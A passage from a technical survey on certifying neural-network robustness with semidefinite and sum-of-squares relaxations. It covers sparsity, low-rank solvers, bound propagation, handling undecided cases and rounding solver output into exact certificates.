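then shows that the quadratic is non-negative on the graph. At v = 0.5, it gives a lower bound of 0.417 on tanh v, compared with 0.381 from the best sector on the interval from 0 to 1. The true value is 0.462. Above v = 0.715, the sector is tighter, so it makes sense to use both.

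The certificate for q involves only two variables, so it requires little computation, and one certificate can serve every neuron with the same input limits. Putting a cubic or higher-degree approximation directly into the network problem would raise the whole SDP to order two, whereas with verified quadratics it can stay at order one. Khalife and colleagues report tighter enclosures of the outputs for networks with smooth activations. Higher orders are also possible. Azuma and colleagues recount that Newton and Papachristodoulou used sparse certificates to tighten bounds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks.

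### Equilibrium networks

An *equilibrium network* replaces a stack of layers with one layer whose output feeds back into itself. Its output x solves

x = max(Wx + Uu + b, 0),

where the maximum applies to each entry. In 2021, Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, verified such networks with the ReLU encoding. The only change is that v = Wx + Uu + b now depends on x itself. The conditions are still quadratic, and the number of variables depends only on the inputs and the single hidden layer.

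The equation can have several solutions. For one neuron with W = 2 and a total input of −1 from the other terms, both x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy x = max(2x − 1, 0). *Monotone* equilibrium networks restrict W so that there is exactly one solution for every input. For one neuron, the restriction is W < 1. With W = 1/2 and input u, the solution is x = max(2u, 0).

Chen and colleagues use first-order relaxations to bound the margin directly, to bound how fast the scores can change with the input, and to enclose all possible scores in an ellipsoid. Direct margin bounds were the most efficient for robustness checks on MNIST digits, and all three methods did better than an earlier bound on the rate of change. A single bound on the rate of change over a large region can be reused for many data points, without solving a new SDP for each one. Suppose no score can change by more than δ within the adversarial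 region. The true class's score may fall by δ while another class's score rises by δ, so the prediction is safe if the true class leads every other class by more than 2δ at the data point.

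## Reducing the cost of the semidefinite program

On networks with a few hundred neurons, each first-order semidefinite program took about 25 minutes. A second-order program for a network with 784 input pixels and 500 neurons would need a 5.5-terabyte Gram matrix. The long running time and the large matrix both come from the number of monomials in the certificate.

### How fast the matrices grow

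The rows of the main Gram matrix correspond to the monomials of degree at most k in n variables, where k is the relaxation order. Each monomial matches an arrangement of k stars and n bars. The number of stars before the first bar is the exponent of x₁, the number between the first and second bars is the exponent of x₂, and so on. Any leftover stars go after the last bar. For n = 3 and k = 2, x₁x₃ is ∗||∗| and x₂ is |∗||∗. The matrix therefore has C(n + k, k) rows, one for each arrangement.

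The product of two such monomials can have degree 2k, so matching coefficients gives C(n + 2k, 2k) equations. At eight bytes per entry, the sizes are:

| Variables | Order | Rows of the Gram matrix | Memory for the matrix | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 66 | 35 kB | 1,001 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 212 MB | 4.6 million |
| 784 | 1 | 785 | 4.9 MB | 308,505 |
| 784 | 2 | 308,505 | 761 GB | 15.9 billion |

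In the second row, the Gram matrix takes up only 212 MB, which any laptop can store, but solving the SDP needs far more memory and time. Interior-point methods, the standard SDP solvers, take a few dozen steps, and each step solves a linear system with one unknown per equation. The matrix of that system is generally dense, so with 4.6 million unknowns it takes up 169 terabytes. Factorising it at a trillion operations per second takes about a year.

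Order one is easier because each monomial of degree at most two comes from exactly one pair of rows. The bound t and the multipliers then determine the whole Gram matrix, so a solver can treat them as the only unknowns, and there are only a few per neuron. Each step then takes time proportional to about n³. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, give a more pessimistic n⁶ for time and n⁴ for memory, which matches a linear system with about n² unknowns. Either way, large image classifiers are out of reach. (The aircraft band's checks, with 10 rows and 35 equations each, need none of the remedies below.)

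### Splitting the matrix along the layers

Many entries of the Gram matrix can be zero because most pairs of variables never appear together in a constraint. In

2x² + 2xy + 2y² + 2yz + 2z² = [x² + (x + y)²] + [(y + z)² + z²],

x and z never multiply each other, and the 3×3 Gram matrix splits into a 2×2 block for x and y and another for y and z. Two small semidefinite conditions replace one larger one.

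Such a split always exists when the graph of the variables is chordal. This graph has a node for each variable and an edge between any two that appear together. It is *chordal* if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. In that case, a matrix with zeros for every pair of variables not joined by an edge is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite blocks, one for each maximal group of mutually connected nodes.

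A ring of four shows what can go wrong without a shortcut. The quadratic

(3/2)(w² + x² + y² + z²) + 2wx + 2xy + 2yz − 2wz

is never negative, since the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix is 3/2 − √2 ≈ 0.086. Splitting it into four 2×2 blocks would give each block an off-diagonal entry of 1 or −1, so the block's two diagonal entries would have to add up to at least 2. That makes 8 in total, and the matrix has only 6 on its diagonal. Adding a shortcut to the graph fixes this, at the cost of 3×3 blocks.

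In a feed-forward network, a neuron's conditions involve only its own output and the outputs of the previous layer, a structure called *correlative sparsity*. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) therefore groups the variables of each pair of consecutive layers. For a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of ten neurons, the full Gram matrix at order two has 5,356 rows, and there are about 5 million equations. With groups of at most 20 variables, the largest block has 231 rows, and there are about 88,000 equations.

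At order one, the split does not reduce accuracy. At higher orders, the bound can be weaker than the one from the full program, because the certificate cannot include products of variables from distant layers. The method also rules out constraints that link distant neurons, so Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the pair inequalities that helped Fazlyab and colleagues. Wide layers also limit how much the split reduces computation. With 784 inputs and one hidden layer, the only group contains every variable.

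*Term sparsity* removes or separates monomials instead of grouping variables. The Gram matrix for u⁴ − u² + 1 had zeros between u and the other two monomials, so it splits into a 2×2 block for 1 and u² and a single entry for u. For Motzkin's polynomial, setting one variable to zero eliminated six of the ten possible monomials before any search. If a certificate exists, one still exists after either step. More aggressive versions keep only products that already appear in the problem, so they may discard a product that the certificate needs.

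Newton and Papachristodoulou combined both kinds of sparsity and tested the combination on random networks with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. For ReLU networks with 100 layers, their method without sparsity exceeded the limit when layers had more than two neurons. The lowest-order sparse version was as accurate as the program of Fazlyab and colleagues and scaled better. With degree-two multipliers, the bounds were nearly exact on a network with eight layers of eight neurons, but computing time grew quickly with depth at that width.

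### Speed-ups on binary networks

A *binary* neural network restricts each hidden neuron's output x to 1 or −1, the sign of its weighted input v. Two conditions describe it, x² = 1 and xv ≥ 0. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, prove that the first-order relaxation of these conditions can be worse than a linear program. They repair it with redundant constraints. If s is the weighted sum without its bias, and W is the sum of the absolute weights, then s lies between −W and W, so

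(1 + x)(W − s) ≥ 0 and (1 − x)(W + s) ≥ 0.

Adding these products and a sharper encoding of the sign guarantees that the first-order bound is at least as tight as the linear one. Each product involves only one neuron and the previous layer, so adding them preserves the sparsity.

They compared the sparse SDP with an exact solver on 100 images of handwritten digits, allowing the exact solver 600 seconds per image. These are results for a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons and pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

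| Region and radius | Certified by SDP | Certified by exact solver | Mean time, all images (SDP / exact) | Mean time, images the SDP certified (SDP / exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.002 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s / 0.04 s | 3.6 s / 0.04 s |
| ℓ∞, 0.008 | 21 | 50 | 10.8 s / 252 s | 8.2 s / 1.4 s |
| ℓ∞, 0.012 | 6 | 12 | 38 s / 428 s | 27 s / 192 s |
| ℓ₂, 0.078 | 36 | 30 | 19.5 s / 447 s | 15.2 s / 278 s |

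Yang and colleagues report average speed-ups of 4.5 times for ℓ∞ regions and 11.4 times for ℓ₂ regions, and more than 50 times in some of the hardest cases. These averages should be interpreted with care because they include fast "undecided" results. At ℓ∞ radius 0.008, the exact solver was much slower overall but about six times as fast as the SDP on the images that the SDP certified. The exact solver also certified more images than the SDP in every ℓ∞ test. The SDP's clearest gain is at the larger ℓ₂ radii, where it certified more images and the exact solver often ran out of time. The SDP also improves greatly on the linear relaxation, which certified only one image at ℓ∞ radius 0.008.

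### Raising the order in selected places

A certificate that uses order two for only a few monomials can still give a tighter bound. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues used this idea in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, a year before their work on equilibrium networks. They bounded a network's *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which a score can change with the input.

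For a network with one hidden layer, let u be the vector of the neurons' slopes. Each slope is 1 if the neuron's weighted input v is positive and 0 if it is negative, which two conditions express:

u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)v ≥ 0.

If A holds the first layer's weights, u the activation derivatives and c the output weights, the gradient of the score is Aᵀ(u ∗ c). For ℓ∞ changes to the input, the Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the gradient's absolute entries. This equals the maximum of tᵀAᵀ(u ∗ c) over all possible u and all t with entries between −1 and 1, so the problem is quadratic in t and u together.

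The relaxation uses one first-order moment matrix for all the variables and adds a small second-order matrix for each input's pair (xᵢ, tᵢ) and each neuron's pair (uⱼ, vⱼ). The equation v = Ax + b connects all the groups, so the relaxation treats it only at first order. For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the first-order matrix has 2,569 rows, and the 1,284 second-order matrices have six rows each. The full second-order matrix would have 3.3 million rows.

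The bound is sound and at least as tight as the first-order one. But raising the order of the small matrices does not guarantee convergence to the true value, because the linking equation stays at order one.

On a trained digit classifier of this size, Chen and colleagues lowered the bound on the Lipschitz constant from 17.9 at order one to 14.6, but the computation took 3.4 hours instead of 48 minutes. Random sampling showed the true value is at least 9.7. With one reusable bound for each pair of classes, they certified 67.6% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, compared with 65% for the older gradient bound. Separate first-order SDPs for each image had certified about 80% on what appears to be the same network, so reuse saves time but certifies fewer images.

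### Valid bounds from an unfinished search

Interior-point solvers are designed to find an accurate optimum, but verification needs only a valid lower bound on the margin, which a rough certificate can provide. Dathathri and colleagues therefore search over the multipliers directly and convert every candidate into such a bound.

Scale the inputs and neuron outputs to lie between −1 and 1. Any choice of valid multipliers gives a quadratic q(x) that is no greater than the margin wherever the constraints hold. Write q(x) = c + ½vᵀMv, where v = (1, x), and choose a number κᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry of v. With D as the diagonal matrix of these numbers,

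q(x) = c + ½vᵀ(M + D)v − ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ².

If M + D is positive semidefinite, the middle term cannot be negative. Since vᵢ² ≤ 1, the margin is then at least c − ½ Σ κᵢ. If the smallest eigenvalue of M + D is −s instead, adding s to every κᵢ repairs the matrix. For N variables, this gives the bound

m* ≥ c − ½ Σ κᵢ − ½(N + 1)s,

which holds for every choice of multipliers and every κ ≥ 0.

The triangle from the maximum-cut example shows the effect of a better choice of the κᵢ. The sum x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has a true minimum of −1 on the box. With every κᵢ = 0, the smallest eigenvalue is −1, and the bound is −½ × 4 × 1 = −2. Setting κᵢ = 1 for the three variables and leaving it at 0 for the constant makes the matrix positive semidefinite and raises the bound to −3/2, the best possible at order one. A search that stopped early, at κᵢ = 0, would have returned −2, which is a looser but still valid lower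 bound.

Most of the computation goes into finding the smallest eigenvalue. Iterative methods can estimate it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and for a neural network each product takes only a few forward and backward passes. The solver therefore never stores the matrix. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and it can run on the same graphics processors as the network. But these methods converge slowly and sometimes imprecisely. The final eigenvalue also has to be reliable, because underestimating s makes the bound too high.

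The optimum is the same as that of Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation, so any gain comes from reaching larger networks. Dathathri and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained adversarially but not for verifiability. Compared with linear relaxations, the verified share rose from 1% to 88% on MNIST digits at ε = 0.1, and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10 colour images at ε = 2/255.

### Low-rank solutions and why they need a certificate

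Another way to save memory is to work with the moment matrix and write it as Z = YYᵀ, where Y has only r columns. This *Burer–Monteiro factorisation* makes Z positive semidefinite automatically. For 784 pixels and 500 neurons, Y has 2,570 entries at r = 2, while Z has 826,255 distinct entries. But the problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum.

That can make the bound invalid here, although it would be harmless on the certificate side, where any solution gives a valid bound. The relaxation's minimum t is a lower bound on the true margin, but any other feasible moment matrix gives a value at or above t, which may exceed the true margin.

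Take the margin

m(x) = 2 − (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁)

on the box [−1, 1]⁵. When every variable equals 1, the margin is −3. With r = 2, the factorisation replaces each variable with a vector in the plane of length at most 1, and each product with an inner product. Place the five vectors around a circle at intervals of 72°. Each inner product is cos 72° ≈ 0.309, so the value is 2 − 1.545 = 0.455. No small change to the vectors lowers it, and a local solver can stop there. Anyone who took 0.455 for a lower bound would certify a predictor that fails.

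A dual certificate catches the mistake. At the false solution, the optimality conditions give every constraint 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0 the multiplier 0.309. The certificate then needs

0.309(x₁² + … + x₅²) − (x₁x₂ + … + x₅x₁)

to be a sum of squares, but this is −3.455 when every variable equals 1. If the vectors all point the same way instead, the value is −3, the multipliers are 1, and the required identity exists:

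m(x) = −3 + Σ(1 − xᵢ²) + ½[(x₁ − x₂)² + … + (x₅ − x₁)²].

This proves that −3 is the true minimum. When a check fails, the solver can add a column to Y and continue. In three dimensions, the five vectors can tilt out of the plane together, which lowers the value and lets the search leave the point where it was stuck.

Hong-Ming Chiu and Richard Zhang applied this approach to the first-order ReLU relaxation in 2023. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested that solver on nine networks with ℓ₂ regions. On a small digit classifier, the solver certified 53% of the images, and attacks showed that no sound verifier could certify more than 54%. Each image took about 18 minutes, and the other eight networks were too large for the solver.

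### The doubly non-negative relaxation

In August 2026, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues extended low-rank solving to a tighter relaxation in *(DNN)²*. This relaxation requires the moment matrix to be *doubly non-negative*, meaning positive semidefinite with no negative entries. The requirement is weaker than the exact completely positive formulation, but it is tractable. In the two-neuron example, it corresponds to adding every product of two linear constraints.

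The extra constraints make it harder to check whether a solution is global. For the ordinary first-order relaxation, the optimality conditions usually determine the multipliers uniquely, so one eigenvalue computation is enough. With a constraint on every entry of the matrix, many sets of multipliers satisfy the conditions, and one set may fail to certify a solution that another certifies. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix. If the maximum is at least zero, the solution is global.

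They first tested the method, with r = 2, on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. It found the relaxation's global minimum in 95% of cases, and the check confirmed it. They then varied the width and depth, with 100 networks for each configuration. The relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two cases, and the low-rank solver found the global minimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the configuration. The check never accepted a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of cases, the bound was exact but the search for a certificate timed out.

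The accuracy is striking, but these networks are tiny and untrained. Zhang and colleagues also timed the low-rank solver on networks with k inputs and k hidden layers of k neurons, using an input region that contained a single point. It was slower than an interior-point solver on small networks, but its time grew much more slowly, and the interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11. These scaling results are incomplete because the times exclude the search for a certificate, which is an SDP as large as the original and was solved with an interior-point solver. Until a faster search exists, the low-rank solver can produce tight candidate bounds at scale but can't prove them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the search can stop as soon as it finds any valid set of multipliers, which may make a faster method possible.

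### Certificates from linear programs

Replacing the semidefinite condition with a stricter one can make the problem easier to solve. Amir Ali Ahmadi and Anirudha Majumdar proposed two such conditions in 2014:

- **DSOS** requires the Gram matrix to be *diagonally dominant*: each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A linear program can search for such a matrix.
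- **SDSOS** requires the Gram matrix to be a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two rows. This needs a second-order cone program, which is harder than a linear program but easier than an SDP.

Both conditions imply that the polynomial is a sum of squares, so the proofs remain sound. For the earlier example 1 + 2tx + 4x², DSOS finds a proof only when t is between −1 and 1. SDSOS finds one over the whole range from −2 to 2 because the matrix has only two rows.

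With more rows, SDSOS also misses some proofs. For example, it cannot certify (x + y + z)², although this is a square. Each of the three pairs of rows would need diagonal entries adding up to at least 2, for a total of at least 6, but the matrix's diagonal entries add up to only 3. For the triangle's sum on the box, DSOS and SDSOS both give a lower bound of −3 at order one, while the SDP gives −3/2. The bound of −3 already follows from each of the three products being at least −1. Neither DSOS nor SDSOS reduces the number of monomials, so the matrix keeps all its rows.

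*Handelman certificates* avoid Gram matrices altogether. If linear inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 describe a bounded region, every polynomial that is strictly positive there is a sum of products of the gᵢ with non-negative coefficients. The Bernstein identity 1 − 3x + 3x² = (1 − x)³ + x³ is an example. Finding the coefficients is a linear program. But every product of this kind is positive in the interior of the region, which makes interior minima difficult. For (x − ½)² on the interval from 0 to 1, the best bound at an even degree d is

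−1/(4(d − 1)),

which is −1/4 at degree two and −1/36 at degree ten. It never reaches the true minimum of zero, although the polynomial is already a square.

Linear programs of this type are not always faster either, because the number of products also grows quickly. Chen and colleagues compared their partial second-order relaxation, an SDP, with an earlier linear-programming method based on products of constraints. For one fully connected network with 80 inputs and 80 neurons, the degree-three linear program took 71 seconds and bounded the Lipschitz constant by 4.68, while the SDP took 10 seconds and gave 2.68. The degree-four linear program ran out of memory. When most of the weights were zero, it finished with a slightly tighter bound than the SDP (1.43 against 1.45), but took 128 seconds instead of 3. Part of the SDP's advantage comes from describing the neurons' slopes exactly, since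 the linear method allows any slope between 0 and 1.

### Adding one semidefinite multiplier to bound propagation

*Bound propagation* verifies a network without solving a separate optimisation problem for each layer. It replaces each ReLU with linear bounds and combines them backwards through the layers to get a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the inputs. The dual-norm formula then gives the minimum of this bound over the region. Standard versions construct the ReLU bounds on a box, so for an ℓ₂ ball they use the enclosing box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

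Chiu and colleagues derive the bounds on the ball itself. For a function Σ cᵢ max(xᵢ, 0) on a ball of radius ρ around the origin, bound propagation chooses the slopes gᵢ. The difference cᵢ max(xᵢ, 0) − gᵢxᵢ equals (cᵢ − gᵢ)|xᵢ| when xᵢ is positive and gᵢ|xᵢ| when it is negative, so it is at least −φᵢ|xᵢ|, where φᵢ is the largest of 0, gᵢ − cᵢ and −gᵢ.

On the box, every |xᵢ| can equal ρ at once, so the linear bound needs an offset of −ρ Σ φᵢ. On the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an offset of −ρ‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the Euclidean length of φ. This can be up to √n times smaller in magnitude. For −max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0) on the unit disc, with both slopes equal to −½, the offset improves from −1 to −0.707. This raises the lower bound on the function from −1.707 to −1.414, the function's exact minimum there.

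The same offset comes from a semidefinite relaxation with a multiplier λ > 0 for the ball. Since −φᵢ|xᵢ| ≥ −½(λxᵢ² + φᵢ²/λ), the offset is

−½(λρ² + ‖φ‖²/λ),

and the best λ gives −ρ‖φ‖. If the ball has a different centre, a similar formula still holds for every λ ≥ 0, and the verifier adjusts λ together with the slopes. Each layer needs only one such number, whereas a full SDP needs about n². The saving comes from ignoring most of the relationships between neurons. Chiu and colleagues prove that the bound is optimal only for a single layer and a ball centred at the origin.

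They tested the method, SDP-CROWN, on the first 200 test images for each network. In the table, α-CROWN is standard bound propagation with optimised slopes, and GCP-CROWN adds branching and extra constraints. The Lipschitz column uses a simple bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

| Network | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
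| MNIST, small fully connected | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0% | 19.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional (CNN-B) | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

On the last network, which has about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while GCP-CROWN took 286 seconds and certified far fewer images. The Lipschitz results were strong because Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, so the comparison provides little evidence about networks with ordinary training. On the first network, GCP-CROWN and the low-rank SDP both certified more images than SDP-CROWN, but they took 173 seconds and 18 minutes per image, respectively, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. SDP-CROWN is designed for ℓ₂ balls and extends to ellipsoids.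 It has no such advantage for an ℓ∞ region, because the enclosing box is the region itself.

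## Reading the solver's answer: certified, refuted or undecided

A semidefinite program returns a bound t and some matrices. If t is negative, the predictor may still be correct on the whole region, because the relaxation may be loose. If t is positive, the matrices still need checking, because solvers use floating-point arithmetic and so satisfy the equations only approximately.

### A safe predictor with a negative bound

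Take the margin

m(x) = 1.2 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃

on the box [−1, 1]³. This is the triangle from the maximum-cut example plus a constant. The three products add up to at least −1 on the box, so the true minimum is 0.2 and containment holds. But the best order-one certificate is

m = −0.3 + ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + ½[(1 − x₁²) + (1 − x₂²) + (1 − x₃²)],

which gives a bound of −0.3. Anyone who reads that as "unsafe" rejects a correct predictor.

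As in the maximum-cut argument, the minimum over the box occurs at a corner. Every xᵢ² equals 1 there, so a better proof can add those equations to the problem. Let q = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. Expanding q² and replacing each xᵢ² with 1 gives

q² = 1 + 2(q − 1) + [3 + 2(q − 1)] = 4q.

At the corners, then, q = q²/4 and

m = 0.2 + q = 0.2 + (q/2)².

Since q has degree two, this is an order-two certificate, and it proves the exact minimum.

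The equations alone would not have helped at order one, because the moments behind the bound of −0.3 already have Ẽ[xᵢ²] = 1. Order two alone does help. With s = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃,

3.3s + 3.4225 = (1.85 + s − 0.4(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²))²
  + 0.06[(x₁² − x₂²)² + (x₂² − x₃²)² + (x₃² − x₁²)²]
  + τ₁(1 − x₁²) + τ₂(1 − x₂²) + τ₃(1 − x₃²),

where τ₃ = 0.6(x₁ + x₂ − ⅔x₃)² + x₃²/75, and τ₁ and τ₂ follow the same pattern. Hence s ≥ −1.038 and m ≥ 0.16 on the box, which is enough for containment.

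But without the equations, order two cannot reach 0.2. The margin equals 0.2 along the whole edge from (1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, 1), and along the opposite edge. In a certificate for 0.2, every term would be zero on both edges, so τ₃ would have to be a multiple of (x₁ + x₂)². The same holds for τ₁ and τ₂. If any of these multiples were positive, σ₀ would contain some xᵢ² with a negative coefficient and no xᵢ⁴, which is impossible for a sum of squares. If all were zero, σ₀ would be q, which is −8 at (3, −3, 0).

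### Working through an undecided case

Searching for a counterexample by local descent takes the least computation of any step, because it needs only the margin and its gradient. In the example, descent ends at a margin of 0.2 from almost any starting point. The centre is an exception because the gradient there is zero. The true minimum is therefore between −0.3 and 0.2. It makes sense to stop once many random restarts have failed to lower the best value.

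**The moment matrix provides candidate inputs.** The solver has already computed this matrix, so reading a candidate from it takes almost no extra computation. The simplest candidate is the point of means, Ẽ[xᵢ]. In the example's symmetric solution, this is the centre of the box, where the margin is 1.2. Random draws from a Gaussian with the same moments work better, and Awasthi and colleagues use them for quadratic classifiers. Since Ẽ[(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)²] = 0, the coordinates of every draw sum to zero, so they have mixed signs. Replacing each coordinate with its sign gives a corner where the margin is exactly 0.2.

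A rank test can show that the bound is exact. Let Mₜ be the moment matrix for monomials of degree at most t. When the constraints have degree one or two, Nie (2011) checks whether Mₜ₋₁ and Mₜ have the same rank r for some t (*Certifying Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy via Flat Truncation*). This t can be no larger than the relaxation order, and 2t must be at least the margin's degree. If the ranks agree, the moments up to degree 2t come from an actual probability distribution on r points of the region. These are all worst-case points, and if the bound is negative, they are counterexamples.

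The lower edge of the parabolic band shows how to extract the worst-case points. At order two, M₁ and M₂ both have rank two, and the moments imply that y = −½ and u² = ½ at every such point. Multiplying by u turns 1 into u and u into u² = ½, so the matrix of this operation in the basis (1, u) has rows (0, ½) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues, ±0.707, are the u-coordinates of the two nearest boundary points. In floating point, the rank of a moment matrix depends on which of its eigenvalues are treated as zero, so the margin should always be evaluated at the extracted points.

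A bound can be exact even when the solution fails the rank test. Nie's example is minimising x³ over the interval from 0 to 1. At order three, the solution has Ẽ[xʲ] = 0 for j from 1 to 5, but Ẽ[x⁶] can be positive. When it is, M₂ and M₃ have different ranks, but M₁ and M₂ have the same rank and identify the minimiser, 0. In the three-variable example with the corner equations, the order-two bound is exact, but M₁ has rank four and M₂ has rank six, so the test fails. At order three, M₂ and M₃ both have rank six, and the test finds all six worst corners. Without the corner equations, the worst-case points fill six edges of the box, so there are infinitely many. Nie notes that in such cases a solution of the highest possible rank cannot pass the test, and interior-point solvers typically return such a solution.

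**Adding redundant constraints** can tighten the bound. Interval limits on neurons hold throughout the region, as do products of existing constraints, so adding either is always sound. At order one, each adds a single multiplier. A constraint can help only if its average under the current pseudo-expectation is negative. Otherwise, the current solution already satisfies it, and adding it leaves the bound unchanged. In the example, the products (1 ± xᵢ)(1 ± xⱼ) average ½ or 3/2, so none of them helps. This step ends when no available constraint has a negative average.

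The corner equations are different because they are false in most of the box, so they need a separate argument that at least one worst-case point satisfies them. But they also shrink the problem, from ten monomials to seven at order two.

**Splitting the region** replaces one semidefinite program with two of about the same size, so d rounds can produce 2ᵈ programs. Only the pieces with negative bounds need further work. Halving the example's box at x₁ = 0 does not improve the order-one bound, because the half with x₁ ≥ 0 contains the face x₁ = 1, and the bound on that face alone is still −0.3. But m is linear in x₁ and in x₂, so it is enough to check the four cases where both are ±1. In these cases m becomes 2.2 + 2x₃, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.2 − 2x₃, each with a minimum of 0.2. If several rounds leave the worst bound unchanged, it is better to split on other variables or stop.

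**Raising the order** can come before splitting when there are three variables, because the main matrix has only 20 rows even at order three. With 784 inputs, a full order-two program is too large to solve. There is no general rule for how high to go. Gribling and colleagues recall a theorem of Bellare and Rogaway that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the minimum of a polynomial over a box to within a fixed fraction, below one, of the polynomial's range. Since no order can certify a predictor that fails, each increase should follow another attempt to find a counterexample. Once the time budget runs out, the region stays undecided, and for the risk bounds of a band predictor it counts as not contained.

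### How much to subtract from the bound

A solver can report success and still return a false certificate. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) gives an example of a false barrier certificate, a function meant to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. The solver's log showed no infeasibility or numerical errors.

*Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron, 2026) bounds a function from below along the path of a differential equation, where the function's true minimum is 0.2. The solver returned 0.1999999984 for one of the two dual programs and 0.2000000048 for the other. The second value is above the true minimum, so it is not a valid lower bound, and the first came without a proof that it is one.

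The size of the necessary correction is easy to derive if every variable lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the solver returns t and the matrices G₀, G₁, and so on. Compute what the identity leaves over:

ρ(x) = m(x) − t − z₀ᵀG₀z₀ − Σ gᵢ(x) zᵢᵀGᵢzᵢ.

Floating-point numbers are exact fractions, so a program can compute the coefficients of ρ without rounding. No monomial exceeds 1 in absolute value on the region, so ρ(x) ≥ −R there, where R is the sum of the absolute values of ρ's coefficients.

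Now suppose the smallest eigenvalue of Gᵢ is at least −sᵢ, with sᵢ ≥ 0, and let zᵢ have Nᵢ entries. Then

zᵢᵀGᵢzᵢ ≥ −sᵢ‖zᵢ‖² ≥ −sᵢNᵢ.

If gᵢ is at most Γᵢ on the region, the valid bound is

m(x) ≥ t − R − s₀N₀ − Σ sᵢNᵢΓᵢ.

The three-variable example at order two has 35 coefficients, a 10×10 matrix and three 4×4 matrices, and every Γᵢ is 1. If each coefficient is off by 10⁻⁸ and each matrix has an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸, the correction is (35 + 10 + 12) × 10⁻⁸ = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and containment still holds. With 784 inputs there are 15.9 billion coefficients, and the same error in each would give a correction of 159.

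The computed eigenvalues also contain rounding errors, so sᵢ needs a separate proof. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) uses the Cholesky algorithm, which tries to factor a matrix G as LLᵀ. If it succeeds in floating point, G + 2βI is positive semidefinite, where β depends on G's size and trace and on the machine's precision. For a 10 × 10 matrix with trace 10 in double precision, 2β is below 10⁻¹³.

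If the variables lie between 0 and 1, every monomial is non-negative, so only the negative coefficients of ρ contribute to the correction, which can therefore be smaller. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (Magron, Allamigeon and colleagues, 2014) uses this version. However, rescaling a polynomial of high degree can inflate its coefficients. In one of Henrion and colleagues' tests, which bounded a volume fraction that could not exceed 1, the correction was 4.5. Another method, which absorbed the leftover polynomial into the Gram matrix and tested that matrix exactly, had a correction of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. It also had the smallest correction in the other six tests.

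### Rounding to an exact certificate

Anyone can check a certificate with rational entries using whole-number arithmetic. The classic procedure, from Peyrl and Parrilo, rounds each entry of the Gram matrix to a fraction, then restores the identity by spreading each monomial's remaining error evenly over the matrix entries that produce that monomial. The identity is then exact, but the matrix may no longer be positive semidefinite.

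Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, and let δ be the distance from that matrix to the nearest one that satisfies the identity exactly. According to *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018), rounding is safe if it moves the solver's matrix by less than √(λ² − δ²), which requires λ > δ.

At the best possible t, λ is usually zero. If the bound is exact, σ₀ is zero at the worst-case point x, so z(x) is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue zero. The remedy is to ask for a slightly weaker bound. At t = 0.2, the Gram matrix in the corner certificate is that of (q/2)² and has rank one. At t = 0.1, there is 0.1 left over. Each of the seven monomials has square 1 at a corner, so

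0.1 = (0.1/7)(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₁²x₂² + x₂²x₃² + x₁²x₃²).

Adding these squares raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0.1/7 ≈ 0.014. Rounding all 49 entries to three decimals changes each eigenvalue by at most 7 × 0.0005 = 0.0035, so the matrix stays positive semidefinite.

Another method is to write G = LLᵀ and round L. The product of the rounded factor and its transpose is always positive semidefinite, so rounding causes errors only in the coefficients. *A New Upper Bound for the Turán Density of the Tetrahedron* (2026) rounds the factors to multiples of 1/8,000,000, which weakens its bound by about 8.7 × 10⁻⁸.

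Henrion and colleagues then repair the identity by lowering the bound. For the margin 1 + x on the interval from −1 to 1, the exact certificate is

1 + x = ½(1 + x)² + ½(1 − x²).

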